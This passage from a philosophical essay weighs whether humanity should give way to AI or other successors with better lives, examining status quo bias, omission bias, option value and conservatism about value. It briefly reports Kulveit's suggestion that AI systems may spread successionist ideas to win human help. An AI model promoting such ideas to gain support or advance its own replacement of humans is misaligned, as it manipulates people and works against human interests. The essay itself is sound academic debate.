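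The test is more useful against people who dispute the 120. Suppose someone shares the bioethics council's worry about long lives and says the successors' lives would be worse than ours because they would be too long. Unless this person would also like human lives to be shorter, they believe that the best lifespan for any intelligent being happens to be about ours, and Shiller is right to find this unlikely. Similarly, we can ask someone who says that lives without struggle are empty whether humans should struggle more. If the objector has no good answer, we should trust the low estimate of the successors' future a little less. But the test doesn't work against many of the strongest doubts. For example, someone who fears that the machines would feel nothing hasn't claimed that humans have the ideal amount of anything.

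### Three situations compared

If asking about the opposite change doesn't reveal why people prefer humanity, it may help to vary which population exists in the scenario. The table below does this for the successor case. It is original analysis based on the definitions of the four motives, not experimental results.

Every column uses the same values, 100 for humanity and 120 for the successors, and a human makes the choice. Each row assumes that this person has only the motive listed, and that any motive other than impartial maximising multiplies the value of the future it favours by 1.5.

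| Motive | Humans exist and successors are possible | Neither exists and one is chosen | Successors exist and humans are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial maximising | Successors | Successors | Successors |
| Status quo bias | Humans | Successors | Successors |
| Conservatism about value | Humans | Successors | Successors |
| Partiality towards humans | Humans | Humans | Humans |

An impartial maximiser values humanity at 100 and its successors at 120, and so always chooses the successors. A person who is partial to humans values humanity at 150 and always chooses humans. Someone with status quo bias adds 50% to the value of whichever population exists. They choose humans when humans exist (150 against 120), but choose the successors when neither population exists (120 against 100) or when the successors exist (180 against 100).

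A conservative about value makes the same three choices, and the match is not a coincidence of the numbers. The conservative's reason is to preserve an existing valuable thing, and that reason disappears when the thing doesn't exist. Nebel makes the general point that a deeper reason may justify preferring the status quo even if it applies only while that outcome is the status quo. So if someone would stop choosing humanity once it was no longer in place, their preference depends on what exists, but this behaviour alone doesn't show that the preference is irrational.

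The soft drink example that Nebel uses to introduce status quo bias is ambiguous in the same way. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its classic formula with a sweeter one that had performed much better in blind taste tests. Americans objected because the company had withdrawn the old drink, not because they disliked the new taste. This looks like status quo bias, and Nebel doubts that the old formula was valuable for its own sake. But he allows that some people might regard it as part of their culture, which would have given them a reason to want it back. The protests would have sounded much the same either way, so to decide whether they were reasonable, we need to know whether the drink was the kind of thing worth preserving.

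The last column of the table adds little as it stands, because three of the four motives favour the successors. Exchanging the values makes it more informative. If machine minds exist and their future is worth 100, while a possible human future is worth 120, then impartial maximising and partiality both favour humans, and status quo bias and conservatism both favour keeping the machines. Status quo bias and conservatism would lead to different choices only if the existing population had no value.

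The test would also miss weak motives. If the multiplier were 1.1 instead of 1.5, every motive would lead to choosing the successors in every column. Real people have only ever been in the situation in the first column. Someone who claims to prefer humans even when neither population exists may be partial to humans, or may have failed to set aside the fact that humans exist and that everyone they love is human. In the first column, three of the four motives lead to the same choice, so seeing a person choose humanity rules out only impartial maximising, and only if that person really accepts the figure of 120.

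### Motives for wanting succession

An opponent of replacement can ask the same kind of question about its supporters. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit traces the appeal of AI successors to the discomforts the idea relieves. For most of the essay he sets aside whether the idea is true, though he says he thinks it is false and dangerous.

His explanation begins with people who build AI while knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. This is uncomfortable, because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. These people are also sad that machines may make human achievements irrelevant, dread a future without any value, and fear ending up on the wrong side of history. The warnings about AI also contradict their long-standing belief that technological progress is good. Believing that the machines are our worthy heirs eases the discomfort, because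 it lets the builders see themselves as heroes again and leaves them less to grieve over.

Kulveit thinks the ideas that could support such a belief already exist. People who dwell on human cruelty will find our replacement less tragic. The fight against racism offers a model for treating any preference for humans as bigotry. The AI researcher Richard Sutton compares AIs to children, whom we guide but who grow into their own beings, and we normally want our children to inherit what we have. Other writers present our replacement as inevitable, which makes resisting it seem pointless. Kulveit adds that AI systems may spread softer versions of these ideas themselves, since people may give more help to systems that seem to deserve moral concern.

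This plausibly explains why some people would find succession attractive, but if we apply the explanation carelessly, it would count against too many other beliefs. Richard Ngo objected in a comment on the essay that one could write a very similar piece about concern for AI safety, and that it is bad practice to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Another commenter worried that such explanations could undermine almost any belief. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has suggested that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they have an important secret.

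Kulveit replied that relieving discomfort is only one reason why ideas spread, and granted that belief in AI catastrophe is also a strange and interesting case. He defended his suspicion of successionism by saying that ethics and the far future are so hard to reason about that people can find profound-sounding arguments for almost anything. He added that close to no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. Shiller's paper is a partial exception to that last claim. It has explicit premises and answers objections, and it appeared in a bioethics journal in 2017, before most people had strong feelings about AI. The builder's need to feel heroic doesn't explain the paper well, so we have to look for any faults in its premises.

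Changing the example might help reveal other successionists' motives, as it did for people who prefer humanity. Suppose the successors were a gentle species that had evolved on another planet, nobody on Earth had helped make them, and their arrival was easy to prevent. Their future is still worth 120. An impartial maximiser should welcome them as much as machines, while someone who wants to be a hero, a parent or on the winning side should lose interest. Or suppose machine minds already ran the world, with a future worth 100, and could step aside for humans whose future would be worth 120. A supporter of replacement who wanted to keep the machines would have to explain why we should choose the better future only when it belongs to machines.

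## Replacing humanity versus letting it fade: omission bias and the doing-allowing distinction

Humanity could give way to successors in two ways. A government might run a programme that ended human births to make room for machines, or birth rates might keep falling while machines multiplied and nobody intervened. Suppose that in both cases a human future worth 100 is replaced by a successors' future worth 120. Someone who objects only to the programme is objecting to what people do rather than to the outcome. That objection could come from omission bias, which makes harm seem worse when it results from acting, or it could rest on a sound moral principle.

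### Vaccines and salad dressing

The best-known evidence for omission bias concerns imaginary vaccines. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, first published in 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron told people that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. They asked how deadly the vaccine could be before people would refuse it for their own child. A parent who only wanted the child to live would accept a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000. Most people set their limit well below that, and among those who did, the average was about 5. They treated one death from the vaccine as roughly as bad as two from the flu. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

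In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) asked 41 people a similar question. With flu again killing 10 in 10,000, 20% said they probably wouldn't give their child a vaccine that killed 1 in 10,000. That rose to 34% for a vaccine that killed 5 and 51% for one that killed 9.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, used a story about a tennis player called John, who can beat the champion Ivan Lendl only if Lendl is ill. John knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient of the house salad dressing and plans to recommend it. In one ending he does, and in another Lendl orders the dressing unprompted and John says nothing. Of 33 people who compared these endings, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

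Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated John 0.45 standard deviations more immoral when he spoke. But they also thought he intended the harm more when he spoke, although the story gives him the same motive in both endings. Some of the difference may therefore come from the intentions people attributed to him.

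*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions, and there were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged two choices side by side, their approval depended on the total harm but not on whether someone did the harm or allowed it. Omission bias seems to be real and moderate in size, but many people don't show it. It may also be weaker when people choose between futures than when they blame a government for its choice.

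### Separating inaction from the status quo

The students who left the great-uncle's portfolio alone were keeping the status quo, but they were also doing nothing. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that omission bias may explain some of the findings attributed to status quo bias. To separate the two biases, researchers need cases in which things will change unless someone acts.

Ritov and Baron devised such cases in *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992). When keeping the status quo required action, people preferred to do nothing and let it change. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. When both options led to something new, they still preferred the one that required no action. These results suggest that status quo bias is largely omission bias. Schweitzer (1994) also found that people prefer inaction when neither option is the status quo.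 But he found some preference for the status quo even when doing nothing was not an option, so there are probably two separate biases.

Baron and Ritov's 1994 experiments suggest the same thing. In one, 89 people rated decisions about cholesterol medicine. When a prescription would continue unless the patient asked to change it, 44% tended to favour doing nothing and 22% tended to favour acting. When the patient had to choose a medicine either way, people showed no clear preference for the current one (30% tended to favour it and 25% tended to favour the alternative). But in another experiment, about pension funds, people rated an option about 8 points higher, on a scale from −100 to 100, if it kept the interest rate the same.

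This weakens the second step of the debunking argument, that people favour what exists because it exists. Much of the laboratory evidence for that step may instead show a reluctance to act, which protects humanity only if humanity would survive without anyone acting. This objection applies less to the studies of existence bias, because people who rated acupuncture or chocolate had no action to avoid.

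### The programme and the fade

Humanity can end or survive, and either can happen through action or inaction:

| | Through action | Through inaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity ends** | A government ends human births to make room for successors | Birth rates fall, nobody corrects them, and successors multiply |
| **Humanity survives** | A government raises the birth rate and limits the number of successors | Nobody starts a programme to end births |

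These four possibilities make up two choices. One is whether to start the programme or leave humanity alone, and the other is whether to let humanity fade or rescue it. The next table shows what each motive predicts. It is also original analysis and uses the same multiplier of 1.5 as the earlier comparison of motives.

| Motive | Start the programme or leave humanity alone? | Let humanity fade or rescue it? |
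|---|---|---|
| Impartial maximising | Start it (120 to 100) | Let it fade (120 to 100) |
| Omission bias | Leave it alone (150 to 120) | Let it fade (180 to 100) |
| Status quo bias towards existing policies | Leave it alone (150 to 120) | Let it fade (180 to 100) |
| Status quo bias towards existing beings | Leave it alone (150 to 120) | Rescue it (150 to 120) |
| Conservatism about value, or partiality towards humans | Leave it alone (150 to 120) | Rescue it (150 to 120) |

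Rejecting the programme again rules out only impartial maximising, but people's response to the fade is more informative. Status quo bias appears twice because people can try to keep two things when humanity is fading, a policy of not interfering with births and a world with humans in it. Similarly, people in the pension experiment could keep their fund or their interest rate.

Omission bias and attachment to existing policies produce the same choices, but Ritov and Baron's method can separate them. Suppose the law on family benefits is about to expire, and the government must sign either a renewal, under which births will keep falling, or a new law that will raise them. The government must act either way, so omission bias favours neither option, while someone attached to existing policies will want the renewal.

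A person who would let humanity fade may still be attached to it, because people can have several motives at once. For example, someone might multiply humanity's value by 1.5 out of partiality, and also multiply the value of whatever happens through inaction by 1.5. If humanity's value starts at 100 and its successors' at 120, these become 150 and 180, so this person will let humanity fade.

Baron and Ritov found that people judge an act especially harshly when it leads to the worse of two outcomes. They asked 62 students about two investors who ended up with the same result, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the result was the worse of the two possible, 68% thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better about it. When it was the better one, only 39% did. Someone who truly accepts the figure of 120 thinks the programme leads to the better outcome and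 should therefore show little omission bias, but someone who privately doubts it may find the programme especially repugnant.

People became much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. People seem to weigh the harm an act causes separately from the harm it prevents, unless both fall on the same individuals. Replacing humanity takes a future away from one kind of being and gives it to another, which makes it easy to count the loss and the gain separately.

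A fair comparison must also hold intentions constant. Officials who start the programme mean to end humanity, while officials who ignore a falling birth rate may be careless. Suppose instead that the second group wants successors to take over, knows that a cheap policy would prevent it, and keeps quiet for that reason, as John did at dinner. Anyone who still thinks the programme is much worse must believe that the difference between acting and not acting matters in itself.

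### The case for the distinction

Spranca and colleagues call this belief a bias because they agree with some philosophers that the difference between acts and omissions has no moral importance of its own. Jonathan Bennett, for example, argued that one of the few clear differences is how many ways a person could have moved to bring about the same outcome. John has only a few ways of getting Lendl to eat the dressing and many ways of not stopping him, and it is hard to see why that should matter morally. Peter Singer suggested that the distinction is convenient, because people who feel responsible only for what they do needn't worry about those they fail to help.

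Other philosophers think that doing harm really is worse than allowing it. In an example Warren Quinn adapted from Philippa Foot, a rescuer is driving to save five people from drowning. If a sixth person elsewhere also needs help, the rescuer may leave that person to die and save the five. If the sixth person is trapped on the only road, most people think the rescuer may not drive over them, although in both cases one person would die and five would live. Foot distinguishes starting a sequence of events that leads to harm from allowing one already under way to continue. People usually have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped.

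Quinn suggested that this is because my body is mine only if I have some say over what others do to it, even when they could do more good by ignoring my wishes. If anyone were allowed to run me over whenever that would save two others, my body would be more like a public resource. Fiona Woollard's *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) extends this argument to both sides of the distinction. For something to belong to me, other people must not be free to damage it whenever they have a good use for it, and a ban on doing harm protects me from that. I also must not have to give it up whenever they need it, so my duty to prevent harm has to be limited.

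Shelly Kagan objects in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that defenders of the doing-allowing distinction have not found a way to draw it that both fits our ordinary judgments and has a good justification. Many people say that a doctor who switches off a life-support machine allows the patient to die, but that an enemy who sneaks in and presses the same switch kills the patient. Kagan also doubts that a concern to protect people from harm can explain a rule that leaves five to die to spare one. This is a serious difficulty, though Quinn and Woollard can answer that their rule is meant to protect people's authority over their own lives, not to minimise deaths.

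Kagan also makes an argument, in a 1988 article, that helps defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing. A factor can matter in some cases without making the same difference in every case. Even if John is just as bad whether he speaks or keeps quiet, it may still be worse to run someone over than to leave them to drown. So the experiments can't show that the distinction never matters.

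The distinction is least convincing as a defence of the reluctant parents. Quinn and Woollard want to stop us from sacrificing one person for the sake of others, but the vaccine and the flu threaten the same child, who is safer with the vaccine. Refusing a vaccine that kills 5 when the flu kills 10 looks like a mistake, even if doing harm is often worse than allowing it.

### When nobody is harmed

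A government that ended births by sterilising people against their will would be doing what Quinn and Woollard forbid, however good the successors' lives were, whereas one that merely failed to raise the birth rate wouldn't interfere with anyone's body. Someone who would rather let humanity fade than have people forcibly sterilised therefore has a principle to appeal to and needn't be biased.

But Shiller's proposal rules out coercion, and the last humans in the successor case can live out full lives. Suppose a government persuades people, by honest means, to have no children, and they are content with that choice. Nobody alive has been injured or has lost anything they wanted to keep. The children they might have had never exist, so they have no bodies or belongings for anyone to interfere with. A principle about doing and allowing harm gives us no reason to object, because nobody is harmed.

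The voluntary programme may even cause less disappointment than the fade, in which millions of people may be unable to afford the children they want. Anyone who still prefers the unplanned decline may be showing omission bias, unless they distrust governments that try to persuade people about having children. The objection that the programme harms humanity itself is about the outcome, so it applies equally to the fade, where humanity is also lost.

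A voluntary programme would need almost everyone to agree. Suppose that 1% of today's eight billion people, or 80 million, kept having children, and that they and their descendants averaged three per couple. Each generation would be 50% larger than the last, and after twelve generations there would be about ten billion people. To complete the replacement, someone would have to stop this minority from having children or take the resources they needed, and the objection to doing harm would then apply in full. The successor case avoids this problem by stipulating that humanity ends without conflict, which is unlikely to happen in reality.

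Letting humanity fade can also count as doing harm. In another of Quinn's examples, a train is running on its own towards a person trapped on the track, and the driver could brake but lets it continue because there are five people to rescue further on. Quinn counts this as doing harm, although the driver doesn't move, because the driver wants the train to keep going. Suppose a company's machines expand automatically onto land that people need to raise families, and its owners leave them running because they want successors to replace humanity. On Quinn's view, the owners are doing harm and can't excuse themselves by saying they only let it happen.

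### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction could be bad. On further-loss views, it would also be bad that humanity no longer existed. The two views therefore disagree about whether an extinction without wrongdoing, suffering or early deaths would be bad at all.

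Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, imagines a superintelligence persuading everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If its arguments were good and it coerced nobody, equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, but further-loss theorists would still see a tragedy. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

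An equivalence theorist can still find the prospect of extinction terrible. Torres adds that going extinct could cause distinctive suffering, because people who know that humanity is ending can't take comfort in life going on. Someone without omission bias might therefore still judge a programme worse than a slow decline, since everyone would know the programme's purpose from its first day, while the decline might frighten nobody for centuries.

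Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a version of the equivalence view in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). Her argument relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which says, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject anything, so she denies that preventing their existence could make extinction wrong. She also denies that the loss of civilisation or intelligent life makes it wrong, except through its effects on people. In her view, extinction can be wrong because of the pain, early death or distress of people who do exist.

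This defence also works against the case for replacement. If people who never exist can't complain about not being born, neither can successors whom nobody builds. A contractualist of this kind can say that it is permissible to let humanity fade, but also that humans do no wrong by carrying on and forgoing the extra 20. A serious drawback is that the same reasoning makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a policy that leads to worse-off people instead of different, better-off ones, which is the problem Shiller's argument starts from.

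James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) questions whether the timing of extinction matters. Humanity will die out eventually, and Lenman argues that from an impersonal, timeless point of view it is hard to say why later would be better than sooner, especially if the total number of people who ever live doesn't matter. Our reasons for wanting humanity to continue beyond us come from our own generation's projects and its attachment to those who come next. If Lenman is right about numbers, the case for the successors is also weaker, because it often relies on there being so many of them. The choice would then depend on the quality of the successors' lives and the particular concerns of the people who have to choose.

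Most accounts of the further loss assume that nothing replaces us. Torres's list of what would disappear with humanity includes future happiness, unfinished projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, and perhaps the only beings able to act for moral reasons. Successors could be happy, finish the science and act morally, so someone who cares only about these things may see no loss if successors replace us. Some writers define "humanity" broadly enough to include artificial descendants, in which case replacement isn't extinction. The further loss that remains is the loss of human beings and their particular ways of living.

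### How much of the resistance concerns the act

Two questions could show how much a person objects to the act and how much to the outcome. First, how good would the successors' future have to be before the person would start a voluntary programme to bring it about? Second, how good would it have to be before they would let humanity fade? If the person gives humanity a weight of *a*, and gives whatever happens through inaction a weight of *o*, the first answer should be 100 × *a* × *o* and the second 100 × *a* ÷ *o*. The product of the answers then depends only on *a*, and their ratio depends only on *o*.

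Suppose someone answers 180 and 125. Then *a*² = 1.8 × 1.25 = 2.25, so *a* is 1.5, and *o*² = 1.8 ÷ 1.25 = 1.44, so *o* is 1.2. This person is somewhat reluctant to act but cares more about the outcome. Even without the reluctance, they would reject any successors' future worth less than 150. Someone who answers 150 and 67 would also reject the programme in the successor case, but their *a* is about 1 and their *o* about 1.5. They object only to the act and would readily let humanity fade.

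Nobody seems to have asked people these questions. Existing evidence suggests that omission bias alone would turn some people against the programme. A weight above 1.2 is enough, and the reluctant participants in the vaccine study behaved as though theirs was about 2. But many people showed no omission bias, and the successor case doesn't involve the deaths that worried the reluctant participants. The sterilisation survey suggests that some people mind the end of humanity even when nobody dies, though in that survey nothing took humanity's place. I suspect that much of the horror at real proposals is about the act, because people reasonably expect a real replacement to involve force. In the successor case, where everyone consents and dies of old age, most of the remaining resistance is probably about the outcome.

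## Uncertainty and irreversibility as reasons to keep what exists

In the successor case, people know that the successors' future would be worth 120, but in reality nobody would know this. An impartial person with no bias might therefore keep humanity for now, even if the odds favoured the successors.

Suppose we don't know whether the successors would be conscious. Their future is worth 240 if they are and 0 if they feel nothing. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the average is still 120. Humanity's future is worth 100 either way. Someone who had to decide today on these figures would choose the successors. But suppose we can also wait, find out whether they are conscious and then choose, and that waiting reduces the value of whichever future follows by a tenth.

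| Choice | If the successors are conscious | If they are not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace humanity now | 240 | 0 | 120 |
| Never replace humanity | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait, find out, then choose | 216 | 90 | 153 |

Waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 100) = 153, the highest value of the three options. The calculation gives humanity no extra weight and assumes no risk aversion. If anything, it undervalues waiting, because the delay may cause no loss if humans end up staying. If the delay shrank only the successors' future, waiting would be worth 158.

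Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Arrow and Fisher applied the idea to wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They argued that when we are unsure how much a natural area will be worth in future, we should be slower to convert it to other uses if the conversion is irreversible. If we leave a forest standing this year, we can still decide next year whether to fell it, a choice we lose by felling it now.

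The argument depends on irreversibility. Suppose the machines kept a store of human embryos and could be trusted to bring humanity back, at 90% of its original value, if they turned out to feel nothing. Replacing humanity now would then be worth 0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 90 = 165, and waiting would no longer be the best choice.

### When to stop waiting

Option value is a reason to delay only until we learn whether the successors are conscious. If they are, replacing humanity is worth 240 and keeping it is worth 100, so an impartial person will replace humanity. Someone who still refuses has another motive, such as partiality or conservatism about value. It is therefore useful to ask cautious people what they would do if they were certain that the successors were conscious.

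With these figures, a perfectly reliable investigation that entails a 10% loss is worthwhile only if the chance that the successors are conscious is between about 8% and 79%. Outside that range we should decide without investigating, keeping humanity if the chance is lower and replacing it if the chance is higher. Option value does not explain why someone who is 95% sure that the successors are conscious would still want another study with the same loss. That person may be showing the tendency Blanchar and colleagues found to demand stronger reasons for changing something than for keeping it.

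Waiting is also pointless if we won't learn anything. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) calls the question of whether AI is conscious intractable. Theories of consciousness disagree about its signs, those signs may not mean the same thing in a machine, and some philosophers think only living things can be conscious. If the delay has a chance *p* of giving us the answer, and we replace humanity when it doesn't, waiting is worth 0.9 × (120 + 50*p*). This exceeds 120, the value of replacing humanity now, only if *p* is above about 27%. If the delay lost 1% of the value instead of 10%, a chance of 2.4% would be enough.

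The paper suggests turning to a more tractable question about valence, whether an AI's experiences would be good or bad. That may help us decide how to treat machines that might be sentient. It doesn't help much here, because if the successors have no experiences, their future is worth 0, however pleasant those experiences would have been.

Even a clear answer is useful only if the people in charge act on it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem for the related argument that we should keep civilisation going because we can always end it later if its future looks bad. According to the post, people living in a terrible future would probably lack the ability or motivation to reflect carefully and stop. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* also concludes that this option value is small,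 because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could make now.

The same could happen with replacement. Companies that profit from the machines might press ahead even after learning that the machines feel nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that we find out and, if we do, a 50% chance that whoever is in charge acts on the answer instead of replacing humanity regardless. The chance that both happen is 25%, which makes waiting worth 119, compared with 120 for replacing humanity now. Someone who wants to wait therefore has a reason to care about who will make the decision later, as well as about research on consciousness.

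### Random changes to a complex system

The example so far has one unknown, but a real replacement would change thousands of things at once. A model from biology illustrates why that might be dangerous. The geneticist R. A. Fisher (not the economist mentioned above) described it in 1930, and *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014) reviews biologists' later work with it.

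The model represents an organism as a point in a space that has one dimension for each of its traits. Somewhere in the space is the best combination of traits, and the further the organism is from that point, the worse it does. A mutation moves the organism a fixed distance in a random direction, and it is an improvement if the organism ends up closer to the best point. When there are more than about ten traits, the chance of an improvement is approximately

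1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*)

Here *r* is the size of the change, *n* is the number of independent traits, and *d* is the organism's initial distance from the best point. Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, so 1 − Φ(*x*) is the proportion above it.

*Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes on the mathematics, derives the formula from the angle between the mutation and the direction of the best point. When there are many traits, a random step goes almost entirely sideways, which takes the organism further from the best point. To make up for this, the step must also carry the organism more than *r*²/2*d* towards that point, but a random step typically moves it only about *r*/√*n* towards or away from it. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives *r*√*n*/2*d*.

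Suppose an organism has *n* = 100 traits and is a distance *d* = 1 from the best point. For a change of size *r* = 0.1, *r*√*n*/2*d* is 0.5, and the chance of an improvement is about 31%. For a change of size 0.5, the expression is 2.5, and the chance is about 0.6%. Very small changes help almost half the time, and a change larger than 2*d* can never help.

The reversal test is weaker for large changes, as the dial with 101 settings showed, and weaker still when many traits change at once. In Fisher's model, a random change of size 0.5 and its exact opposite are both harmful about 99% of the time, even though the organism is not at the best point. For changes of size 0.1, the figure is about 38%.

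Random changes are less dangerous to a system that works badly. If the organism's distance from the best point is 5 instead of 1, a change of size 0.5 has a 31% chance of helping. Experiments cited by Tenaillon support this part of the model. In viruses that infect bacteria, up to 20% of mutations helped very unfit strains, while researchers detected none that helped very fit ones. Shiller, who thinks human life is full of needless misery, could say that humanity is more like the unfit viruses.

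Shiller's better reply is that a designed successor is not a random change. Bostrom and Ord point out that an engineer, unlike evolution, can start with a goal and work backwards to the modifications that would achieve it. In Fisher's model, if the distance to the best point is 1 and the change is 0.5, any step within about 75 degrees of the right direction is an improvement, and a step straight towards the best point halves the distance. With 100 traits, random steps hardly ever fall within that range, but a designer with even a rough idea of the right direction could choose one that does. Designers can also test a change and discard it if it fails.

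But designers have to aim at the right thing. A company that builds machines to do profitable work is not aiming at the best possible future. If profit were unrelated to how well the machines' lives went, the company's design choices would be no better than random at making those lives good. Fisher's model is therefore a reason for caution about machines built for some other purpose that then inherit the world. It is a much weaker objection to successors carefully designed and tested to have good lives. The model also assumes a single best combination of traits, whereas machine minds might live well in a very different way.

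### Knowledge that nobody can state

Designers can aim only at what they know about. Edmund Burke, the politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, thought that long-established institutions contain more wisdom than any one generation could work out for itself. Burkean conservatives conclude that we should hesitate to abolish something even if nobody can explain what it is for.

The history of maize shows that uncertainty can be a reason to keep what exists. People in Mexico and Central America traditionally cooked maize with lime or wood ash. Europeans adopted the crop without the recipe, and many poor people who ate little else developed pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. The treatment releases a vitamin that the body can't easily get from untreated maize, but nobody knew this until the twentieth century, so the cooks had been preventing a disease without knowing it.

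In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Joel Janhonen applies similar reasoning to status quo bias itself. He draws on Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics and argued that repugnance can express wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate. Janhonen thinks the same is true of our unease about change. He argues that we seldom understand the indirect effects of what we alter, so a general reluctance to change protects us from untried solutions. He adds that we may discover the reason for a convention only after we have abandoned it. He therefore does not regard people's failure to explain why they prefer the status quo as conclusive evidence of a mistake. He also doubts that the burden of proof should automatically fall on people who trust their established ways of judging.

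Bostrom and Ord could accept much of this, since they treat such a failure only as grounds for suspicion. Janhonen's harder problem is to say when we should trust the unease. He locates its wisdom in its broad influence on humanity and not in particular cases, which makes it difficult for any particular case to count against it. He accepts that we sometimes need protection from this influence, but he doesn't explain how to recognise when we do. The maize recipe may have come from trial and error, since people who cooked differently became ill. Our unease about another kind of being replacing humanity can't have come from trial and error, because no society has ever learned from experience what happens then.

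Much of what humans know but can't state would also be useless to successors. Machines don't eat maize, and they might not need our customs for settling quarrels or raising children. The Burkean argument is more persuasive about value. Perhaps human lives contain something good that we have never managed to describe. If so, we may have left it out when we estimated humanity's future at 100, and designers may leave it out of the successors because nobody told them to include it. This possibility is a reason to revise the estimates and take longer to decide, even if we give humanity no extra weight.

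### Unexpected gains

In reply to the argument from risk, Bostrom and Ord pointed out that uncertainty also includes the possibility of unexpected gains. We may know as little about what would be good in the successors' lives as about what would go wrong, so a cautious person who imagines only unforeseen disasters is not being impartial.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks uncertainty is a reason never to replace humanity. It is less effective against the argument for waiting, because we can wait and still get the unexpected gains later. Suppose the future of conscious successors might be worth either 440 or 40, with equal probability. The average is still 240, so replacing humanity now is still worth 120. But if we would also learn during the delay which figure is right, waiting is worth 166.5 instead of 153, since we would replace humanity only if the figure were 440. Greater uncertainty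 makes waiting more valuable if we can expect to resolve it.

Unexpected gains count against waiting when they raise the average value of the future, because a delay then loses more. Suppose a delay loses 10% of the future's value and the successors are as likely to be conscious as not. Replacing humanity now becomes the better choice if the future of conscious successors is worth more than 900 on average, because a tenth of that future is worth more than the protection against handing the world to machines that feel nothing.

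A lot therefore depends on how much value would be lost by waiting. If the successors' future would last a million years and be equally good in every century, waiting one century would lose 0.01% of its value, and the threshold would rise from 900 to about a million. The loss would be much larger if humanity might destroy itself before creating any successors. A one in ten chance of that during the wait would reduce the expected value of the successors' future by a tenth, however long that future might have lasted.

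## Conservatism about value: the case that favouring existing things is rational

Uncertainty can justify keeping humanity for a while, but not once we know the successors' future would be better. Someone who would still refuse the successors might believe that existing valuable things deserve a loyalty we don't owe to possible replacements. If this belief is true, it undermines the fourth step of the debunking argument, that favouring what exists does not track value.

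### Cohen's principle

The Marxist G. A. Cohen gives the best-known defence of this belief in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). He argues for a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. The principle doesn't protect bad things, and Pugh and colleagues note that Cohen thought justice always outweighs it. It also doesn't count against making new things, provided we don't destroy old ones in the process.

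Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, which Cohen calls particular value. Someone might care about Michelangelo's *David* itself and not just about its beauty, which another statue could match. Or we can value a thing because of its connection to us, which he calls personal value. A woman may keep her wedding dress when she could have a finer one, and Cohen was attached to a pencil eraser that he didn't think especially valuable. Personal value mainly gives reasons to people who have the connection, whereas particular value gives everyone a reason to preserve the thing. If humanity had particular value, even a visitor from another planet would have some reason to preserve it.

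Pugh and colleagues illustrate the principle with an imaginary choice. Michelangelo could destroy *David*, which is made of a unique material, and use that material to carve an *Eve* that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, we have reason to keep *David*. Someone who would happily make the exchange for a small gain in beauty values only the beauty, not the statue itself.

Nebel takes an example from the Book of Job. God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives Job twice as many animals as before and ten more children. The new animals may make up for the old ones, but the new children don't make up for the dead ones, however good they are. The example shows that we don't regard everything good as replaceable. It is less helpful for the successor case, which involves no killing. Satan killed Job's children, and we can object to that for the children's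 sake without any principle about existing things.

Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement can justify replacing a valuable thing, though we should still regret its loss. He didn't say how large the improvement must be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to weigh the reason to preserve existing valuable things against other considerations. Any figure for the weight of that reason is therefore only an illustration.

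### Why desires can't condemn the bias

Economists often assume that status quo bias is irrational. Nebel (2015) argues that this assumption is hard to defend on the subjective theories of reasons common in economics. On these theories, our reasons for preferring one outcome to another come from what we want, while on objective theories they come from the outcomes themselves.

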